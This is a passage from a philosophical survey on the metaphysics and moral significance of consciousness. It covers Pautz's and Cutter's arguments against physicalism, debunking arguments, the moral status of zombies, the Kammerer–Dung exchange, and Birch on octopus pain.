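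Parfit refused to extend his argument to consciousness, and found it incredible that the question about his wriggling creature could be merely verbal. His position is consistent, because he counts experiences among the ingredients of a person's life. Someone can think that persons are nothing over and above their ingredients and still think that one of those ingredients, experience, is deep. A dualist about experience, for example, could accept everything Parfit says about the teletransporter.

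It is harder for a physicalist to stop at identity, as Parfit did. If she believes that identity can't be deep because it consists in ordinary relations between bodies, brains and experiences, she needs to explain why consciousness can be deep although it consists in ordinary relations between cells. The human and the alien do differ, since one has neurons that fire together and the other has fluid in tubes, so she needn't accept the behaviourist's claim that "conscious" and "not conscious" describe the same state of affairs. But she would have to explain why this difference is deep when the difference between an electronic computer and a hydraulic one is only a matter of engineering.

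## Two nearly identical brain states, one conscious and one not

Some philosophers agree that physicalism leaves no room for a deep divide, and conclude that physicalism is false. They compare two brain states that are much more alike than those of a human and an alien with tubes for a brain. Suppose the two states differ only in the position of a few molecules, but one is agony and the other feels like nothing. The agony is terrible, while the other state doesn't seem bad for anyone. It is hard to believe that a few molecules could make that much difference.

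### Three claims that can't all be true

The puzzle comes from combining physicalism with two other claims. The first, special importance, is that consciousness matters far more than the physical properties that most resemble it. The second, the small difference principle, is that a trivial physical difference can't amount to an enormous difference in how much something matters.

If consciousness has special importance, the agony matters far more than the state that feels like nothing. But if physicalism is true, the two states differ only in the position of a few molecules. That trivial difference would then amount to an enormous difference in importance, which the small difference principle rules out.

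The principle is about what a difference consists in, so it allows small causes to have large effects. Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, points out that one more straw can break a camel's back. But the difference between a healthy camel and one with a shattered spine can't simply consist in a tiny physical difference. Pautz, who named the principle, also allows small differences to add up to a large one, so the principle doesn't imply that a newborn matters no more than an egg.

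A physicalist can first question whether the pair of brain states is possible. If we changed the physical basis of agony a few molecules at a time, she would expect the agony to become a slightly milder pain, then a faint one, then a borderline case, with no single step from agony to nothing. Pautz and Cutter therefore need cases in which one trivial step separates a full experience from none, and each has found a way to construct them.

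Philosophers who accept that the three claims conflict disagree about which to give up. Lee keeps physicalism and gives up special importance. *It probably doesn’t matter whether software can be made sentient* does the same, arguing that physicalism makes it unlikely that consciousness has the significance for moral standing that people assume. Pautz and Cutter are more confident of special importance, so they give up physicalism, or at least one form of it. Someone could also keep both and reject the small difference principle, but then some nearly identical physical states would differ sharply in importance.

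### Mary and the black rocks

Pautz mainly argues against a physicalist theory of how we are conscious of colours and shapes. On this theory, to be conscious of a colour is to be in a brain state that the colour normally causes and that can influence beliefs. Someone who hallucinates a tomato is in the state that red things normally cause, so the theory explains how she can be conscious of red when nothing red is there.

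He then imagines Black-and-White Earth, where every object has a smaller object inside it. Black objects contain red ones, grey objects contain reddish-orange ones, and white objects contain green ones. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so that changing either one changes the other. When an inhabitant called Mary looks at a black rock, her brain detects both the black outside and the red inside, but she sees only the black.

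The physicalist needs a relation that Mary's brain has to the black and not to the red. Pautz assumes there is one and calls it tracking-17. But Mary's brain also has a relation to the red, tracking-18, which is defined the same way except that it goes one step further back along the chain of causes. If being conscious of a colour just is tracking-17, Mary is related to the red in almost exactly the way she is related to the black, even though she isn't conscious of the red at all.

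Pautz finds this absurd. He compares it to a man who had a headache this morning and now tells a friend that he is in a nearly identical state. When the friend sympathises, the man tells him not to worry, because the new state isn't an experience.

Pautz strengthens the argument by imagining a yellow rock inside the red one. Mary's brain has a third relation, tracking-19, to the yellow. On the physicalist's theory, her relations to black and red differ as little as her relations to red and yellow. But of the three colors, she is conscious only of the black, so Pautz thinks her relations to black and red must differ far more than her relations to red and yellow.

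So far the argument has been about similarity. Pautz also has one about what Mary has reason to believe:

1. Being conscious of black, grey and white gives Mary a reason to believe that black is more like dark grey than like white.
2. If the physicalist theory is true, being conscious of these colours is tracking-17.
3. So if the theory is true, tracking-17 gives her reasons of this kind.
4. Tracking-18 is almost the same relation, so it must give her similar reasons.
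5. Her brain has tracking-18 to red, reddish-orange and green.
6. So if the theory is true, she has a reason to believe that red is more like reddish-orange than like green.
7. But she has never seen these colours or heard anything about them, so she has no such reason.
8. So the theory is false.

The physicalist could reject the fourth step and say that only tracking-17 gives reasons. Pautz replies that this would be like saying one degree of friendship creates duties to help while a nearly identical degree creates none. He makes the same comparison with two similar degrees of pain.

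These comparisons don't quite settle the matter. Both degrees of friendship are friendship, and both pains hurt, so neither pair crosses the disputed line between conscious and non-conscious. Someone who thinks importance changes abruptly only at that line won't be persuaded by examples from elsewhere. But she can't explain the abrupt change by saying that tracking-17 has a special extra quality, since on her theory there is nothing more to tracking-17 than its definition.

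In a footnote, Pautz uses the example against Lee. Lee can say that the alien's states give it reasons as good as ours, because the alien and the human are separate subjects. Pautz thinks this becomes much less plausible when both relations belong to one person, because Mary would then have reasons concerning colours she knows nothing about.

Lee's pluralist may have an answer. The brain states that serve as Mary's beliefs about black also track the red inside the rock, in the tracking-18 way. So she might have something like a belief about red, supported by something like a reason, without an ordinary belief or reason. This satisfies the small difference principle without implying that Mary knows what red is like. But it does imply that she has a second body of near-knowledge that she could never notice, which is a real drawback.

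### A physicalist with a different theory of colour

Many physicalists don't accept the theory Pautz attacks. Block and Papineau think the qualities we notice in experience are properties of the brain, so for them Mary isn't tracking a colour on a rock. Pautz assumes that experience presents us with shapes and colours that aren't in the brain, and argues that physicalists must then explain consciousness through its links with the outside world. Conscious Entities' *Mary and the Secret Stones* (2018) complains that he seems to take for granted an old and questionable distinction between qualities like shape and those like colour.

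Pautz gives these physicalists another example. Someone spills perfume, and Mary, now a small child, notices a strong smell and thinks "this is here". A chemical in the air and a pattern in her brain both help to cause the thought. Which of them is the smell she is thinking about? If a simple robot detected the perfume, we could say the question had no answer. Pautz thinks we can't say this about Mary, because one particular quality has caught her attention. But if the physical facts are all the facts, it is hard to see what could make her case different from the robot's.

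This third argument doesn't depend on the sharpness claim. Pautz allows that it may be indeterminate when a baby's experiences begin, but not that it could be radically indeterminate what a conscious being's experiences are like. Papineau is more willing to accept indeterminacy about consciousness, so he may find the conclusion less absurd than Pautz does.

Even if all three arguments succeed, they don't establish dualism. Pautz concludes that being conscious of something can't be defined in physical terms. He compares this with the view that nobody can define what it is to have a reason, although our reasons always depend on ordinary facts. Likewise, brain states might necessarily give rise to consciousness without being identical to it, in which case zombies would be impossible. Pautz is neutral between this view and dualism. His target is "Identity Physicalism", according to the subtitle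 of his chapter "Mary on Black and White Earth" in *The Importance of Being Conscious*.

He also expects scientists to find a profound physical difference between brain states that give rise to consciousness and those that don't. Such a discovery would help his opponents too, because a physicalist could identify consciousness with whatever made the difference and would then have a physical reason to call the divide deep. She would still have to account for Mary's case, in which both relations run through the same brain.

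### A crowd of bodies in one chair

Cutter starts more directly from how much pain matters. *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness* (Cutter, 2017) had already linked the ethics of consciousness to its metaphysics. His argument about many subjects, also a chapter in the 2026 collection, doesn't depend on an imaginary planet.

Your body has no exact edge. Some skin cells are flaking off, a few hairs have come loose, and countless atoms are halfway through being digested or breathed out. One collection of atoms includes a particular doubtful atom, and another leaves it out. If each collection makes up a thing, a vast number of overlapping human bodies are sitting in your chair. Cutter then argues:

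1. Exactly one conscious being is in your chair, namely you.
2. If physicalism is true, at least one of these bodies is conscious.
3. If physicalism is true and at least one of them is conscious, then many of them are.
4. So physicalism is false.

The third premise concerns importance. Suppose you are in agony. If physicalism is true, at least one of the bodies is in agony, and so in a very bad state. If another body, which differs from it by one atom in the left elbow, feels nothing, then its state is nowhere near as bad, and this enormous difference in badness consists in a difference of one atom. Cutter thinks that can't be right, so a physicalist has to say that the second body is in agony too.

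If the chair contains a crowd of sufferers, that can affect whom we should help, though a physicalist might accept the crowd and deny that it makes any practical difference. A large person has far more doubtful atoms than a small one, and so far more overlapping bodies. If a doctor has one dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain, and it is better to relieve more sufferers than fewer, she should give it to the larger patient. Cutter takes this to be a good reason to deny that the crowd exists.

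Perhaps the doctor should count overlapping bodies once, because they share a single pain. Cutter replies that it would still be worse for two people to share a pain than for one person to have it. This is persuasive when we picture two separate people with their own plans and fears, but much less so for two bodies that share all but one atom. A physicalist could reasonably say that our rules for counting people were never meant for such bodies.

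The same puzzle arises for a table with a loose splinter, but it doesn't lead people to dualism about tables. Cutter thinks we can say that only one of the overlapping objects is a table and the others are very like one, because nothing is better or worse off for being a table. But if we told a body in your chair that it was exactly like someone in agony but didn't strictly count as being in agony, that would be "cold comfort". So the argument against physicalism depends on both the importance of pain and the puzzle about vague boundaries.

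Dualists can avoid the conclusion that many overlapping bodies are each conscious. They can say that all the bodies together produce experience in one immaterial subject, or that a law of nature makes only one of them conscious, perhaps at random. The small difference principle allows the second proposal, because a difference of one atom may help to cause a huge difference in experience without the huge difference consisting in it. But a law that makes only one of trillions of nearly identical bodies conscious is at least as strange as the exact laws that Goff found implausible in dualism.

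Cutter admits that a physicalist could also escape by denying that the extra bodies exist. If the only physical things are basic particles and living organisms, there may be just one organism in your chair, with a vague boundary. He thinks this view of what exists is arbitrary and conflicts with common sense, since it implies there are no brains or tables.

### Can values tell us what the world is like?

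It may seem backwards to argue that physicalism is false because it would upset our moral views. Cutter raises this objection with an example. We shouldn't conclude that recycling helps the environment just because we would otherwise have no duty to recycle. We should find out what recycling does and then adjust our views about duty.

Cutter agrees about recycling, but thinks values can sometimes count as evidence. Suppose a philosopher says that people are just collections of atoms, and that no collection survives the loss of one atom. Then nobody who made a promise last month would still exist to keep it. Cutter thinks this is a legitimate reason to doubt the theory, because our belief that promises bind us over time is so basic.

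Parfit's work on identity suggests a different response. When his account of persons conflicted with ordinary views about survival, he kept the account and changed his mind about what matters in survival. Similarly, we could say that a promise binds whoever continues the promiser's life in the right way, even if that isn't strictly the same person. So a clash with morality is some evidence against a theory, but the evidence is weaker if we can keep the important part of the moral belief in another form.

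### Where the debunker comes in

A debunking argument doesn't show that physicalism is true, but it can weaken the case for special importance. Pautz tells his readers to imagine Mary's situation from the first person. When they do, they produce in themselves something like an experience of black, but nothing corresponding to her relation to the red. They would therefore find an enormous difference between her relations to black and to red, however similar the two really were.

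If sympathy depends on the same kind of imagining, we would also judge that only one of the two bodies matters, even if the other's state were just as significant.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could help a physicalist. At most two of the three claims can be true together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2:

P(physicalism) + P(special importance) + P(small difference principle) ≤ 2

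Suppose someone gives the three claims probabilities of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.85, which add up to 2.5. She has to cut at least 0.5 from the total. If the debunker persuades her to lower special importance from 0.95 to 0.5, the total falls to 2.05, and she only has to lower the others by 0.05. But if she has other reasons to believe in special importance and will only go down to 0.8, the total is still 2.35, and she may have to give up physicalism. These figures are invented, but they show that debunking can resolve most of the conflict but not all of it.

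Debunking has less effect on the argument about Mary's reasons. We judge what people have reason to believe partly by what they can tell us, and Mary can tell us nothing about red. Cutter's first premise is also fairly safe, because our belief that one person is in the chair doesn't depend only on having imagined being that person.

### Surer of pain than of any theory

A woman who has just touched a hot stove is more certain that her pain is bad than she is of physicalism or any psychologist's account of why she thinks so. It seems right that she should reject any theory that implies her pain isn't bad. A defender of special importance may say that the debunker asks her to do the opposite.

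But special importance is the claim that pain matters far more than the physical states most like it, not the claim that pain is bad. Nobody has ever compared pain with those states. The woman knows what it is like when an anaesthetic takes the pain away, but the anaesthetic greatly changes what happens in her nerves and brain. Her experience supports the view that pain is much worse than a physically very different state. She can be certain of that and still have no idea how much a state physically very similar to pain would matter.

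The defender can reply that the non-conscious state feels like nothing, just as her hand does under anaesthetic, and that how a state feels is all that matters about it. If so, she can already compare the two states, because she has experienced both pain and numbness. A pluralist will deny that only feeling matters, because she thinks the non-conscious state may have whatever makes pain significant without being pain. Each side is then relying on a claim that the other rejects.

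Lee himself says it may be "harder than it looks" to find a starting point that doesn't beg the question, a remark Madva (2019) quotes in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*. Madva finds the same pattern in a dispute about whether a being without experiences could be morally responsible. One side argues that consciousness doesn't matter for responsibility because it makes no difference to what a being can do, while the other argues that it must make a difference because it matters for responsibility.

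The charge of begging the question applies to only some steps in the debate. Lee doesn't beg the question when he argues that *if* physicalism is true, there are properties very similar to consciousness that are just as significant. Pautz could accept that claim and still reject physicalism. Lee would beg the question only if he used physicalism, without a further argument for it, to conclude against Pautz that consciousness isn't special. Pautz begs the question against pluralists when he calls the similarities between Mary's two relations ludicrous, because pluralists accept those similarities.

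To make progress, we need to ask what else supports each claim. Pautz gives two reasons to find reductive physicalism attractive. First, it needs no extra laws connecting brains with experiences. Second, just after the Big Bang, everything presumably consisted of basic physical properties and combinations of them, so it would be odd if a different kind of property appeared later. Neither reason relies on anyone imagining being someone else. The claim of special importance also needs support that doesn't rely on this, and Mary's ignorance of red may be the best that Pautz can offer.

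## Pain in a being that is not conscious

Pautz and Cutter start from the importance of consciousness and draw conclusions about its nature. Someone who no longer believes that the divide between conscious and non-conscious beings is sharp or deep has to reason in the opposite direction and decide how much it can still matter whether a being is conscious.

Suppose a woman slips on an icy pavement and breaks her wrist, and a zombie walking behind her does the same. The zombie cries out, goes pale, begs the paramedic for morphine and avoids icy pavements for years. Its state does everything the woman's pain does, but the zombie feels nothing. If the moral-weight claim is true, the paramedic should find it easy to decide whom to treat first.

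### Five zombies and a chicken

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, uses zombies to argue that only conscious beings have moral status. In his example, a runaway trolley will hit either one conscious human or five zombies, and you have to choose which, ignoring any effect the zombies' deaths would have on others. Many people would save the human, and so would Chalmers. He is even surer that he should save one human over one zombie.

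Chalmers then offers a choice between saving one conscious chicken and saving a planet of zombies. If zombies have no moral status, we should save the chicken. People disagree about this case, and Chalmers's own intuitions are unclear. In practice he would let the chicken die, because he isn't certain enough that zombies don't matter. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, saving eight billion zombies is worth as much, on average, as saving eight million chickens.

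So the cases give good support to the claim that consciousness matters a great deal, but weaker support to the claim that only conscious beings matter. Chalmers accepts this, and thinks that intelligence, rationality and agency might give a zombie some moral status, perhaps of the kind that some people attribute to trees.

Chalmers thinks a being can matter morally without feeling pleasure or pain, so he doesn't think zombies lack moral status specifically because they lack these feelings. He imagines philosophical Vulcans, loosely based on the characters in *Star Trek*, who consciously see, think and act but never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. They may still want to advance science or help their families, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also considers humans whose pleasures and pains are extremely slight. He finds it obviously false that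 they matter only a fraction as much as other people, and hard to see how the tiny difference between them and Vulcans could make a huge moral difference.

A debunker could use the same kind of argument against the moral-weight claim. The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that has an occasional experience of brightness and no other mental life. The difference between this blob and one that experiences nothing seems tiny. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give the conscious blob partial moral status, but he isn't sure. If that blob matters very little, then being conscious doesn't by itself make a large moral difference. Chalmers suspects that the Vulcans matter because of their conscious thought and agency. But the zombie also plans and acts, and we need to know why its lack of experience should matter so much.

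The trolley cases draw out the judgement that consciousness matters, but they don't explain why it does. They also rely on the kind of imagining that the debunker distrusts. Readers can imagine being the human on the track, but the zombies are described as having no inner experience to imagine. Readers would probably favour the human for that reason even if the zombies' states were just as important.

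### Because it is nothing like real pain

Geoffrey Lee thinks zombie pain seems to matter less because it seems nothing like real pain, so the moral difference rests on a natural difference. He grants that someone could deny this, but thinks she would be revising how people normally think.

This is the linking premise, which connects the moral-weight claim to the depth claim. It leads to a short argument:

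1. Zombie pain matters much less than real pain only because the two are very different in nature.
2. If the depth claim is false, a zombie's pain need not be very different in nature from real pain.
3. So if the depth claim is false, a zombie's pain need not matter much less than real pain.

Physicalists can't allow that an exact physical copy of the woman might feel nothing. But they can allow that a state in a body made of other materials might do everything pain does without being pain, as in the alien with fluid-filled tubes for a brain. In that case, the two patients on the pavement differ only in how their nervous systems work. Physicalists then have to ask whether that difference is enough to make one broken wrist an emergency and the other merely interesting.

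The first premise would be false as a general rule about morality, but it is plausible for pain. Whether a man may ride off on a bicycle depends on whether he owns it, and nobody expects to find a deep natural difference between his bicycle and his neighbour's. But ownership depends on how people are related to the bicycle, while most people think that pain is bad in itself. If two states differ enormously in how bad they are in themselves, something in the states should account for the difference.

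How much confidence someone should lose in the moral-weight claim depends on how probable she would consider it if the depth claim were false. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives the moral-weight claim a probability of 0.95 if the depth claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. If debunking lowers her confidence in the depth claim from 0.9 to 0.5, her confidence in the moral-weight claim falls from 0.885 to 0.625. If she instead gives the moral-weight claim a probability of 0.9 when the depth claim is false, her confidence falls only from 0.945 to 0.925. Philosophers disagree about whether the moral-weight claim would have a high or low probability if the depth claim were false.

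### Four views of two broken wrists

Someone who gives up the depth claim could end up with any of four views.

| View | The woman's pain | The zombie's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter |
| Consciousness matters less | Matters less than we thought | Matters a little, if at all |
| Similar states matter too | Matters as much as we thought | Matters about as much as hers |
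| Pain matters as before | Matters as much as we thought | Matters much less than hers |

Someone would have to believe both that consciousness is the only source of value and that it can't be valuable unless it is deep to conclude that nothing matters. These are strong claims, and anyone who holds both has an obvious reason to give one up. The woman on the pavement wants her pain to stop, and it is hard to see why learning that the pain is a complex physical state should make her wish any less of a reason to help her.

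The next two views both accept that the woman's pain and the zombie's can't be very far apart in importance. One view lowers the importance of her pain, and the other raises the importance of the zombie's. The linking premise is compatible with either, but when two judgments conflict, we should revise the one we have less reason to trust. We have much better evidence that the woman's pain is bad than that the zombie's isn't, because many people have had broken wrists and nobody has found out by experience that a state like the zombie's is harmless. This favours raising the importance of the zombie's pain. But we would then have to decide which other states are similar enough to count. The zombie's state does everything that pain does, and many simpler systems have states that do some of it.

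On the last view, the badness of pain never depended on metaphysics. People knew that broken wrists were bad long before anyone had a theory about whether pain was fundamental. Frankish argues similarly, even about illusionism. This argument is convincing for the woman's pain. But someone who holds this view also thinks that the zombie's pain matters much less, which our long familiarity with pain doesn't support. That person has to reject the linking premise and explain the difference some other way.

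### Why trust introspection about value?

*Ethics without sentience* (Kammerer, 2022) argues that consciousness is probably not especially significant. It assumes that the mind is nothing over and above material processes, and that introspection misrepresents consciousness, for instance by making it seem simple, non-physical and immediately known. On these assumptions, either consciousness doesn't exist, and so can't make anything matter, or it exists but is quite different from what it seems to be.

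Kammerer thinks many people treat sentience, by which he means the capacity for consciousness, as a black box. They agree that it settles who matters and seldom ask why it should, but they disagree about what it is and which creatures have it. He compares this to the way believers could agree that everyone must obey God's will and still disagree about what God wanted and who could find out.

If consciousness does exist, Kammerer has two arguments against giving it this role. One is that physicalism leaves it unsettled whether many non-human beings are conscious, whereas moral status needs to be settled. He thinks the other may be more serious:

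1. We were so sure that pain is bad because introspection seemed to show it beyond doubt.
2. If physicalism is true, pain is not what introspection makes it seem.
3. So if physicalism is true, we should put much less trust in what introspection seems to show about the value of pain.

This argument would hold even if researchers identified consciousness with one exact brain process, F, which every animal either definitely had or definitely lacked. Kammerer says we would still have to ask why F should be particularly valuable. Looking inward made us sure of its value, but we now know that F is not at all like what we thought we found.

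He doesn't claim to have shown that pain isn't bad. At best, the belief that pain is bad would have the same standing as our other moral beliefs, some of which have turned out to be wrong. Most ancient Greeks, for example, seem to have believed that slavery was not intrinsically wrong.

Kammerer treats introspection less like the jammed fuel gauge and more like a witness who has been wrong about several important matters, and whose other testimony we should therefore trust less. How much less depends on whether that testimony is of the same kind as the mistakes.

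Kammerer also suspects that people first saw value in objects, such as goodness in a cool drink and badness in a predator. Then, at least as early as Protagoras and Epicurus, they began to doubt that objects could contain value, so they moved it into their pleasures and pains, where it could still be exactly as it appears. Many philosophers tell the same story about colours, which supposedly moved from objects into the mind after Galileo. This might explain why philosophers consider the badness of pain uniquely certain, but it does less to explain why everyone else cares about pain.

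Kammerer recommends basing ethics on something like desire. Pain is usually bad because the animal wants it to stop. We can define desire by what it does, so someone who knew enough about how an animal worked could in principle tell what it wanted without relying on introspection. On this view the zombie's broken wrist is bad too, because the zombie strongly wants relief. But Kammerer warns against using desire to draw another all-or-nothing line. On some views even bacteria have very basic desires. A human can want something to flourish and also want to go on wanting that, and he thinks this kind of caring matters more.

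Peter Carruthers, who also denies that consciousness can settle which animals matter, thinks people can continue to care about animals exactly as before. Kammerer objects that people cared about animals' pain partly because they were so certain that their own pain was bad, and that they can't give up the grounds for that certainty and still rely on it.

### Dung's defence and Kammerer's reply

Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, rejects both of these arguments, and Kammerer answered him in 2024.

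Dung defends weak sentientism, the view that consciousness sometimes contributes to value or moral status in its own right. Kammerer replies that he attacked a stronger view, which he calls distinctive sentientism, that conscious states matter in a way that the most similar non-conscious states don't. He compares this view to sexism. Men have rights, but a sexist who thinks men have special rights is wrong, because women have the same rights. Likewise, the woman's pain could matter without mattering more than the zombie's.

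Kammerer is right that weak sentientism doesn't help the paramedic. Dung does compare conscious states with unconscious ones, saying, for example, that excruciating pain is much worse than unconscious processing that causes reflexive pain behaviour. But a reflex does only a little of what pain does, whereas the zombie's state does all of it, so the paramedic can't use this comparison to decide whom to treat first.

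Kammerer and Dung also disagree about whether physicalism would leave it unsettled which beings are conscious. Kammerer draws on Papineau's point that it may be unsettled whether "conscious" refers to a type of brain tissue or to the function it performs. Dung replies that this problem arises only for physicalists who reject the type-A view that an ideal reasoner could work out the facts about experience from the physical facts.

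For a type-A physicalist, "consciousness" may work like "water". Our rough idea of water as a clear liquid that freezes at zero degrees is enough to pick out H2O. Our rough idea of consciousness, which includes beliefs such as that people are usually conscious of the objects they report, might also pick out one property.

Kammerer answers with a story about twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves as Bob and never appear together. Someone who meets both will think of Bob as one man, but this doesn't make "Bob" refer to only one twin. Similarly, our ideas about consciousness don't all refer to the same property. Many people doubt that a nation would form a conscious mind if its people did the work of neurons, which suggests that neurons matter. But many also think that a man would stay conscious if silicon chips gradually replaced his neurons, which suggests the opposite. Kammerer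 adds that if our shared idea of consciousness could settle such cases, people would disagree about them far less.

This is a strong reply, but Dung also argues that we should give up the kind of physicalism that conflicts with sentientism, because sentientism is better supported. Cutter used moral beliefs in the same way, as evidence about the nature of the mind. This strategy works only for someone who is still confident of the moral belief, and Kammerer's argument from justification is meant to reduce that confidence.

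Dung replies that introspection misleads us by making consciousness seem non-physical, but is a good guide to whether we are in pain or seeing a tomato. Those judgements are neutral about what consciousness is, and he thinks judgements about value are too. Drawing on Muehlhauser, he suggests that someone whose foot hurts is thinking roughly, "Whatever this is, this is really bad." That thought could be true whether or not pain is physical.

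Kammerer gives three reasons to doubt this. First, people were exceptionally confident that pain is bad, and exceptional confidence is easily undermined. One error in the Bible should shatter the faith of someone who considers every word infallible, but it needn't bother someone who expects only grains of historical truth. Second, introspection misleads us into thinking that we know our experiences immediately, and this may be why our judgements about their value seemed so secure. Someone who trusted a builder because a letter called him uniquely reliable should trust him less once she learns that the letter was mistaken. Third, distinctive sentientism requires us to judge that conscious states have a value that sets them apart from other states. This judgement resembles the ones that mislead us, which also make consciousness stand out from everything else.

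He admits that the two of them could keep arguing about which judgements resemble which, and that it is hard to say how much confidence we should lose.

Dung seems to have the stronger argument about the woman's own pain. Her thought that it is bad doesn't depend on a theory of what it is, and she can admit that she was a little too certain without becoming unsure. But this doesn't help distinctive sentientism, which compares her pain with a state that nobody feels. Nobody can attend to a non-conscious state from the inside and find that it doesn't matter, so introspection can't support the comparison even if it is perfectly reliable about pain.

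### Can a zombie be worse off?

Andrew Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, offers an argument that doesn't depend on looking inward. He distinguishes what makes a life go better or worse from what kinds of things can be better or worse off at all. He argues that all and only conscious beings can be better or worse off. If he is right, the fall leaves the woman worse off but cannot do the same to the zombie.

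He points out that some questions don't seem to apply, such as whether a houseplant has a life worth living or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. He also thinks a theory should find one feature that all beings with welfare share, rather than a list of features. Consciousness is a natural candidate because it concerns how things feel for someone, just as welfare concerns how good things are for someone.

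Andrew Lee's view gives him a reply to those who base ethics on desire. Someone could hold that satisfied desires are what make lives go well, and that even thermostats have desires, but that only conscious beings benefit when their desires are satisfied. He compares this with weight, which depends on mass. An object has mass but no weight if no gravitational force acts on it. Similarly, the zombie could have a frustrated desire for morphine without being worse off.

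This shows that an ethics of desire needs a further premise, that frustrating a desire is bad for whatever has it. But the houseplant example is less informative about zombies, because it isn't nearly so strange to ask whether the zombie was better off before it fell. Andrew Lee could say that we don't then mean welfare in the full sense, but he would need to show this.

Andrew Lee is neutral about the nature of consciousness and would rather treat his theory as a starting point than derive it from something deeper. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore hold that pain matters as before, and debunking the depth claim wouldn't directly undermine the theory. But a physicalist who accepts it has to say that one complex physical property allows a being to fare well or badly while very similar properties don't. If the theory is a starting point, she can't explain this difference by anything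 more basic. And even if the zombie has no welfare, it might have moral status for another reason, since Lee assumes only that welfare is enough for moral status.

Chalmers tentatively suggests that welfare might need consciousness because things are genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. Perhaps, he says, this is because only such a being is acquainted with anything. He cites the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, who has written about the moral role of acquaintance. But a being may be able to recognize what is valuable without acquaintance. A zombie could learn that a painting is beautiful or a sacrifice noble, and plan its life accordingly. Shepherd is very tempted to think that such a being would deserve some moral consideration, even if none of its mental states had any value in itself.

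In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) also rejects the idea that a being must be conscious to have moral standing. He thinks mental states that may have no felt quality can account for much of a being's moral standing. In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) argues that many accounts of the moral importance of consciousness beg the question, and that they can't explain apparent differences in moral status between and within species. For example, most people think killing a human is worse than killing a mouse, though both are conscious. Levy concludes that we should take seriously the view that moral status depends on functional properties, to which consciousness might add relatively little.

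The comparison between humans and mice shows that consciousness isn't all that matters, but a being might still have to be conscious to matter at all. Chalmers is attracted to such a view, on which any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full moral status. Levy's charge of begging the question is harder to answer. Anyone who says that the zombie's plans don't count because it isn't conscious has assumed what she needed to show.

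The limits of imagination may make us care too little about zombies, but intuitions in their favour can also mislead us. Shelly Kagan imagines that you are about to cut open a small robot to see how it works when its mother runs up and begs you to stop. He has no doubt that it would be wrong to continue, even if neither robot is conscious. Uriah Kriegel, by contrast, thinks you can't harm a collection of metal plates. Kagan's story makes it very easy to imagine a frightened child and a desperate mother, so readers may care too much because they sympathise with feelings that the robots, by stipulation, don't have.

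Two chapters in *The Importance of Being Conscious* address the same issue. Papineau's "Consciousness is not the Key to Moral Standing" takes a position close to Levy's. Geoffrey Lee's "Consciousness, Pseudo-Consciousness, and the Moral Significance of Consciousness" extends his earlier interest in states that resemble consciousness into ethics.

### Debunking the moral belief directly

The argument so far has challenged the moral-weight claim by challenging the depth claim. A debunker could also challenge the moral-weight claim directly, by arguing that we dismiss the zombie's pain because of how our sympathy works, and that we would dismiss it even if it mattered as much as the woman's.

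The best-known argument of this kind applies to morality as a whole. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Ancestors who looked after their children and avoided injury tended to leave more descendants, whether or not any moral truths held independently of what anyone valued. Someone who believes in such truths can say that our values match them by coincidence, which would be extraordinarily lucky, or that selection favoured ancestors who could detect them, which Street considers a poor scientific explanation. Street concludes that there are no independent moral truths.

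An argument like this applies easily to the belief that pain is bad. Animals that didn't mind injury tended to die young, so we would probably hate pain and call it bad whether or not its badness were an independent moral truth. If that is enough to debunk a moral belief, we lose our reason to think that the woman's pain matters as well as our reason to think that the zombie's doesn't. The same argument would debunk the belief that frustrated desires are bad, so Kammerer would lose his replacement for sentience. We would then have no idea whether anything matters, though we wouldn't have shown that nothing does.

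This difficulty is less serious for beliefs about nature. Someone who debunks the depth claim can still use physics and biology to find out which differences in nature are deep, because those sciences don't rely on anyone's sense of a divide. It is much less clear what we could use to check a moral belief except other moral beliefs.

So to undermine just one moral belief, a debunker has to find a fault in it that other moral beliefs don't share. For example, Persson and Savulescu point out that we empathise more readily with those close to us than with strangers. People who learn this rarely give up on morality. Instead, they conclude that a stranger's toothache matters more than it feels like it does, because they already believe that distance doesn't make a toothache less bad.

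To treat the zombie like the distant stranger, the debunker needs a similar belief, that our inability to imagine a state from the inside doesn't make it less bad. A defender of the moral-weight claim will reply that we can't imagine the zombie's pain from the inside because there is nothing there to imagine, and that this is why it doesn't matter. Her reply is reasonable if feeling is something deep that the zombie lacks, but much less convincing if the zombie's state differs from pain only in how its nervous system produces the same effects. The direct argument therefore can't settle how much the zombie's pain matters unless we also know how different it is from the woman's.

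## The octopus, if nothing settles whether it is conscious

People catch, cook and experiment on octopuses every day, so we have to decide how to treat them, which we don't have to do with zombies. In a 2021 study, the biologist Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. They groomed the injection site, and lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, stopped the grooming. They also came to avoid the chamber where the injury had happened and to prefer the one where they had spent time after getting lidocaine.

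The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) discusses this experiment in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*. Animal welfare scientists widely regard such results as evidence of pain. Sceptics reply that an octopus might treat injury as bad and relief as good without feeling either. Birch hopes science will eventually help settle who is right, but it can do so only if there is a fact to find, and he argues that on a popular form of physicalism there may not be one.

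### Interests that register in experience

Birch defends a version of the moral-weight claim that he calls the higher priority principle. Under this principle, interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve higher moral priority than the interests of a non-conscious being that behaves similarly.

The word "register" deals with two awkward cases. If a creature like the blob on the ocean floor experiences brightness, that is no sign that its life is going well or badly, so Birch doubts that the creature gains any priority. Chalmers's Vulcans can consciously notice that their plans have failed, so they do gain priority. An octopus presumably makes no plans that it could reflect on and endorse, so if its interest in avoiding injury registers at all, it registers through pain.

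The principle leaves open whether non-conscious beings have interests that count for a little or none that count. It also leaves open whether a conscious interest outweighs any number of non-conscious ones or only any single one. Birch doesn't explain why conscious experience should make this difference, and says there may be no deeper explanation.

### One word and two properties

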